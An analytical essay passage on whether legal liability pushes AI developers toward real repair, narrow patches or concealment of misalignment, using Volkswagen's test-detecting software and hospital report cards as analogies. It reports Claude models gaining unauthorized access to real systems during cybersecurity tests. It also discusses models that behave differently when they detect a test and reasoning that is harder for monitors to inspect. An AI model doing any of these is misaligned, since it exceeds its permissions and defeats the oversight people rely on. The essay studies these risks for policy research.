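Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied American industries where work could cause disease many years later. As liability for such diseases grew, hazardous work moved to small companies, which could go bankrupt without putting a larger company's assets at risk. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. This supports the prediction that companies will sometimes avoid paying for a latent harm instead of preventing it, though a comparison of industries can't rule out every other explanation for the growth.

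The finding applies better to AI deployers than to the largest developers. Training a frontier model takes a lot of money, so a developer can't easily make itself too small to sue. But it can leave the riskiest uses to small customers, such as a start-up that offers therapy through a chatbot. A victim could still try to sue the developer under the component-part rule, which would make this strategy less effective.

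Volkswagen concealed the emissions of its diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen later admitted that a software update it had presented to regulators and customers as an improvement had made the software better at recognizing a test.

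The pressure on Volkswagen came from regulation rather than tort law, so regulators can also reward good test results instead of good behavior. Like Volkswagen's cars, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, whereas an AI model could learn to detect tests during training without anyone at the company wanting it to, so there might be no incriminating messages for a plaintiff to find.

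In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. Hospitals and surgeons responded to the report cards by operating on healthier patients, which made their results look better. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall the report cards led to more spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients.

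An AI company could similarly improve its record by avoiding difficult users. For example, a chatbot that ended every conversation that mentioned despair would be linked to fewer suicides, but some of the people it cut off might have benefited from talking to it. Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm because they followed heart attack patients whether or not a surgeon operated on them. An equivalent study of chatbots would have to follow the people the chatbot turned away. The comparison is weaker for hidden misalignment, because an AI company can't avoid the users it harms if it doesn't know who they are.

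These three examples are famous because something went wrong, so they probably make companies look worse than they usually are. Liability can also remove a hazard, as when lawsuits largely ended asbestos use in the United States.

Anthropic's response to its own incidents in 2026 is a more recent and more hopeful example. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic could have blamed only the test environment, which a contractor had misconfigured in some cases, so its response shows that a visible incident can direct attention to the disposition behind it. But Anthropic had already described both tendencies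 in earlier system cards, and knowing about them had not prevented the incidents. Its explanation is also not evidence that later models have less of either tendency, or that fear of lawsuits influenced the response.

### Repair, concealment or no effect

Liability could therefore have three effects on an AI model that might all look the same in court. Suppose a model causes 100 visible failures and 100 hidden ones a month, and lawsuits lead the developer to cut the visible failures to 20.

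| | Visible failures | Hidden failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lawsuits | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Real repair | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No effect on the hidden part | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Concealment | 20 | 180 | 200 |

A real repair changes the disposition behind both kinds of failure, as Anthropic's training on ethical advice seems to have done to some extent. A filter that targets only the failures in the lawsuits prevents 80 failures, which is still a large benefit to the people it protects, but leaves the hidden ones as they were. Under concealment, the model causes as much harm as before, but 80 victims who could once have sued no longer notice what happened. This might happen because the developer trained the model to avoid only detectable misbehavior, or because the company made the failures harder to trace.

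When a company responds quickly to a lawsuit over one product, it seems most likely to leave any hidden misalignment unchanged, because a filter or a narrow patch is usually enough to prevent the next suit. It is more likely to correct the underlying disposition when that disposition causes many kinds of visible failure, or when the company tests its fixes on situations it did not train for. Concealment is the hardest outcome to estimate. Højmark and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues show that training can produce models that behave well only under certain conditions, but not how often a developer under legal pressure would produce one. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who look for misalignment in that reasoning may now miss more of it.

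None of this research measures how liability affects a model's dispositions, because the experiments on models did not involve lawsuits and the other studies looked at car makers, hospitals and hazardous industries. Counting lawsuits would not be enough, because the number falls in all three cases. A researcher would need to compare models from before and after a legal change, such as a ruling in the San Francisco ChatGPT cases, using an audit that the developers had never seen.

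The researcher would also need a comparison group of developers that the change did not affect. These could be hard to find, because most large developers sell in many countries and often offer the same model in all of them. New versions also differ in many ways unrelated to the law. It might be better to study one company's records of which fixes it considered after a lawsuit, which one it chose, and how each performed on a separate audit, though normally only the company would have those records.
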